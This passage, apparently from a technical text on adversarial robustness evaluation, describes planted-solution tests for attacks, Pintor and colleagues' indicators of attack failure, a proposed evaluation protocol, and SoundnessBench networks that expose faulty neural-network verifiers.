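All these tests compare one search with another, so they can miss a weakness that the searches share. A planted-solution test compares the search with a known answer, as the GPT-2 tests in the previous section did for text. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a test for image classifiers. They alter the network so that every tested image has an adversarial example, then run the developer's own attack on it:

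1. **Keep the features.** Leave every layer except the last unchanged. The output of these layers is the image's list of features.
2. **Draw two groups of points.** Take the clean image and 999 random points inside the box, then one corner of the box. A gap of 5% of ε separates the inner points from the corner.
3. **Train a new last layer.** Fit a linear classifier with two classes that puts the inner points in one and the corner in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
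4. **Match the original.** Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
5. **Attack.** Run the attack from the clean image and check whether it finds any allowed perturbation in the corner's class.
6. **Compare with guessing.** Try random points as well, using about as many queries as the attack.

The corner is an adversarial example by construction, so if the attack doesn't find one, the attack is at fault. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images to test the published evaluations of 13 defences, all of which had been broken by later attacks or by Zimmermann and colleagues themselves. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed the test.

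One of the defences that failed the test had not been broken before. Its developers had reported 60.15% accuracy, but their attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised the attack's success rate on the test to 100% and lowered the defence's accuracy to at most 1%.

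For defences that reject suspicious images, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, once with a planted example that escapes the detector and once with a planted example that triggers it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version, but it shouldn't pass both.

Adding inner points or moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted corner makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate at any setting, it fails the test. The test is too easy to reveal much if random guessing does almost as well as the attack.

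The two flawed evaluations that passed the test show its limits. In one, the developers had given a working attack the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because its two-class network always classifies the clean image correctly. In the other, which evaluated the feature-scattering network discussed earlier, random guessing found the planted class more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner points.

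A high score also doesn't guarantee that the attack works on the original network, because the new last layer changes the landscape. The first two-pixel network shows how. Its features are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9) and h2 = ReLU(0.9 − x1 − x2), and we plant the darkest corner of the box. This new layer separates the corner from every inner point:

```
score for the planted class = h2 − h1 − 0.095
                            = 0.805 − x1 − x2
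```

The score is linear, so PGD finds the planted corner from every start. On the original network, seven in eight runs still fail, because its last layer raises the wrong class's score when either feature increases. A new layer that used only h2 would also separate the points, but its gradient would be zero over seven eighths of the box, so the same attack would usually fail. Failing a planted test is therefore stronger evidence against an attack than passing one is for it.

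### Warning signs during the attack

Pintor and colleagues look for faults in the attack's own records. Their six indicators also suggest what to repair.

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Use a smooth approximation or the logits |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random draws |
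| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or change their size |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a substitute network but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails without a limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

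The evaluator checks the first two before the attack and the next three afterwards, repairing faults and repeating the attack as needed. If the attack still fails without an explanation, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack last. Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. It affected 23% of the images in a reproduction of the original evaluation of a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer.

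They applied the repairs to seven defences with reported weaknesses, using 100 test images for each. No defence kept more than 9% accuracy. No indicator gave a warning on an adversarially trained network that had 48% accuracy under 100-step PGD.

The indicators do not detect an attack that climbs smoothly to the wrong local maximum. In the two-pixel example, Run A has a nonzero gradient and a stable loss, and with enough steps it ends at the highest loss it reached. It also succeeds when the perturbation limit is removed, because brightening both pixels to 1 gives the wrong class a score of 5.5 against 2. None of the six indicators is triggered, yet the box contains an adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues warn that a more powerful attack may succeed even when no indicator is triggered.

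Smooth loss curves are equally limited evidence, as the Fashion-MNIST study from August 2026 illustrates. Durgule adversarially trained one network at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.2. After 20 steps of PGD, the networks had similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) but very different robust accuracies (8.35% and 68.24%).

The similar losses and the 60-point difference in accuracy come from boxes of different sizes, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. Durgule measured the losses at ε = 0.1, where the networks' accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The large difference appeared at ε = 0.2. The experiment therefore shows that loss curves in a small box don't predict robustness in a larger one, but not that networks with similar losses can differ this much in the same box.

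Durgule also measured how well successive gradients agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, agreement averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust network, trained at ε = 0.2. Steady gradients are therefore not a reliable sign of robustness either. The study used one small architecture and one dataset, recorded a single PGD run for each of 3,000 images per network, and did not use AutoAttack.

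### A protocol for one network

An evaluator can combine these experiments to test the first three claims on one network at a fixed ε. "Similar" and "much higher" have no agreed meaning, so the evaluator should set thresholds before seeing results. The sample sizes and thresholds here are suggestions for an adversarially trained network. A loss counts as much higher if it is at least 0.1 higher, which means the true class's probability is about a tenth lower.

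1. **Check the gradients.** Look for zero gradients, errors and unstable losses on 100 correctly classified images. Pintor and colleagues used ten, but ten images have a 35% chance of missing a fault that affects one image in ten.
2. **Choose the number of steps.** Draw 1,000 correctly classified test images at random. Run PGD with several step sizes and double the number of steps until the best losses stop changing.
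3. **Measure the spread.** Run PGD from 100 random starts on 300 of these images, and record the loss, margin and prediction for every run.
4. **Change the attack.** On all 1,000 images, attack each wrong class separately with a logit-based loss. Then use starts that vary the network's outputs, transferred examples and the end points of other attacks. Continue PGD on cross-entropy from the best points, and give ordinary PGD the same total number of gradient steps.
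5. **Search without gradients.** Run Square Attack on all 1,000 images, and give it at least 100,000 queries on 100 of them.
6. **Plant solutions.** Run the planted-solution test on 512 images for every gradient attack. If an attack scores below 95%, repair it and repeat the steps that used it.
7. **Try to prove the result.** Run an exact solver on every image that survived, or on a random sample if there are too many. Report undecided images separately.

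| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Concentration claim | On more than 5% of the 300 images, the best PGD run's loss is at least 0.1 above the median run's |
| First-order claim | On more than 5% of the 1,000 images, another gradient attack reaches a loss at least 0.1 above PGD's best |
| Near-optimality claim | On more than 5% of the images tested, any attack or solver finds a loss at least 0.1 above PGD's best |

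Solvers usually search for a negative margin, but the evaluator can compute the cross-entropy loss by running the network on the solver's perturbation. The evaluator also needs a separate count of images whose predictions differ between runs.

The third step takes 30,000 runs. If none of the 300 images had a wide spread, then probably fewer than 1% of the images in the test set would have one. This would be good evidence for the concentration claim, which is only about how PGD runs usually end.

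The other two claims are easier to refute than to confirm. Finding a perturbation with a much higher loss refutes them for that image, whichever method found it. But if every search fails to find one, a higher maximum may still exist in a region that none of the searches covered. Only an exact solver or a proved upper bound can rule that out.

### Hidden examples and faulty solvers

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, show how completely adversarial examples can escape strong attacks. They trained 26 small networks, each with ten planted adversarial examples, on random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. One part of the training loss made the network wrong at the planted points, and the other part, adversarial training, removed examples that PGD could find. They also kept up to 300 earlier perturbations per input and trained on those, because correcting the network on one perturbation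 often made it wrong on another.

They then attacked each input with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of 5,000-step PGD. Every attack failed on 206 of the 260 inputs with a planted example. These inputs are tiny compared with images, and the training deliberately hid the examples. The hidden examples also tend to lie extremely close to the decision boundary, at an average distance of less than 0.001 per input value on two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured it. The networks therefore show that attacks can badly overestimate robust accuracy, but not that attacks miss examples with much higher losses.

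These networks were designed to test solvers, and versions of three of the four solvers wrongly labeled some of the vulnerable inputs robust. Two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had the same error because they shared a software library that handled one type of layer incorrectly. Agreement between solvers can thus be as misleading as agreement between attacks. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

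An evaluator can check a solver's adversarial example by running the network on it, but a verdict of "robust" has no equally simple check. It is therefore sensible to test the solver first on networks with planted adversarial examples. The annual verification competition has adopted this test. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in its 2025 set for this test has a counterexample, so a solver that reports one as verified probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an updated set that includes a residual network.
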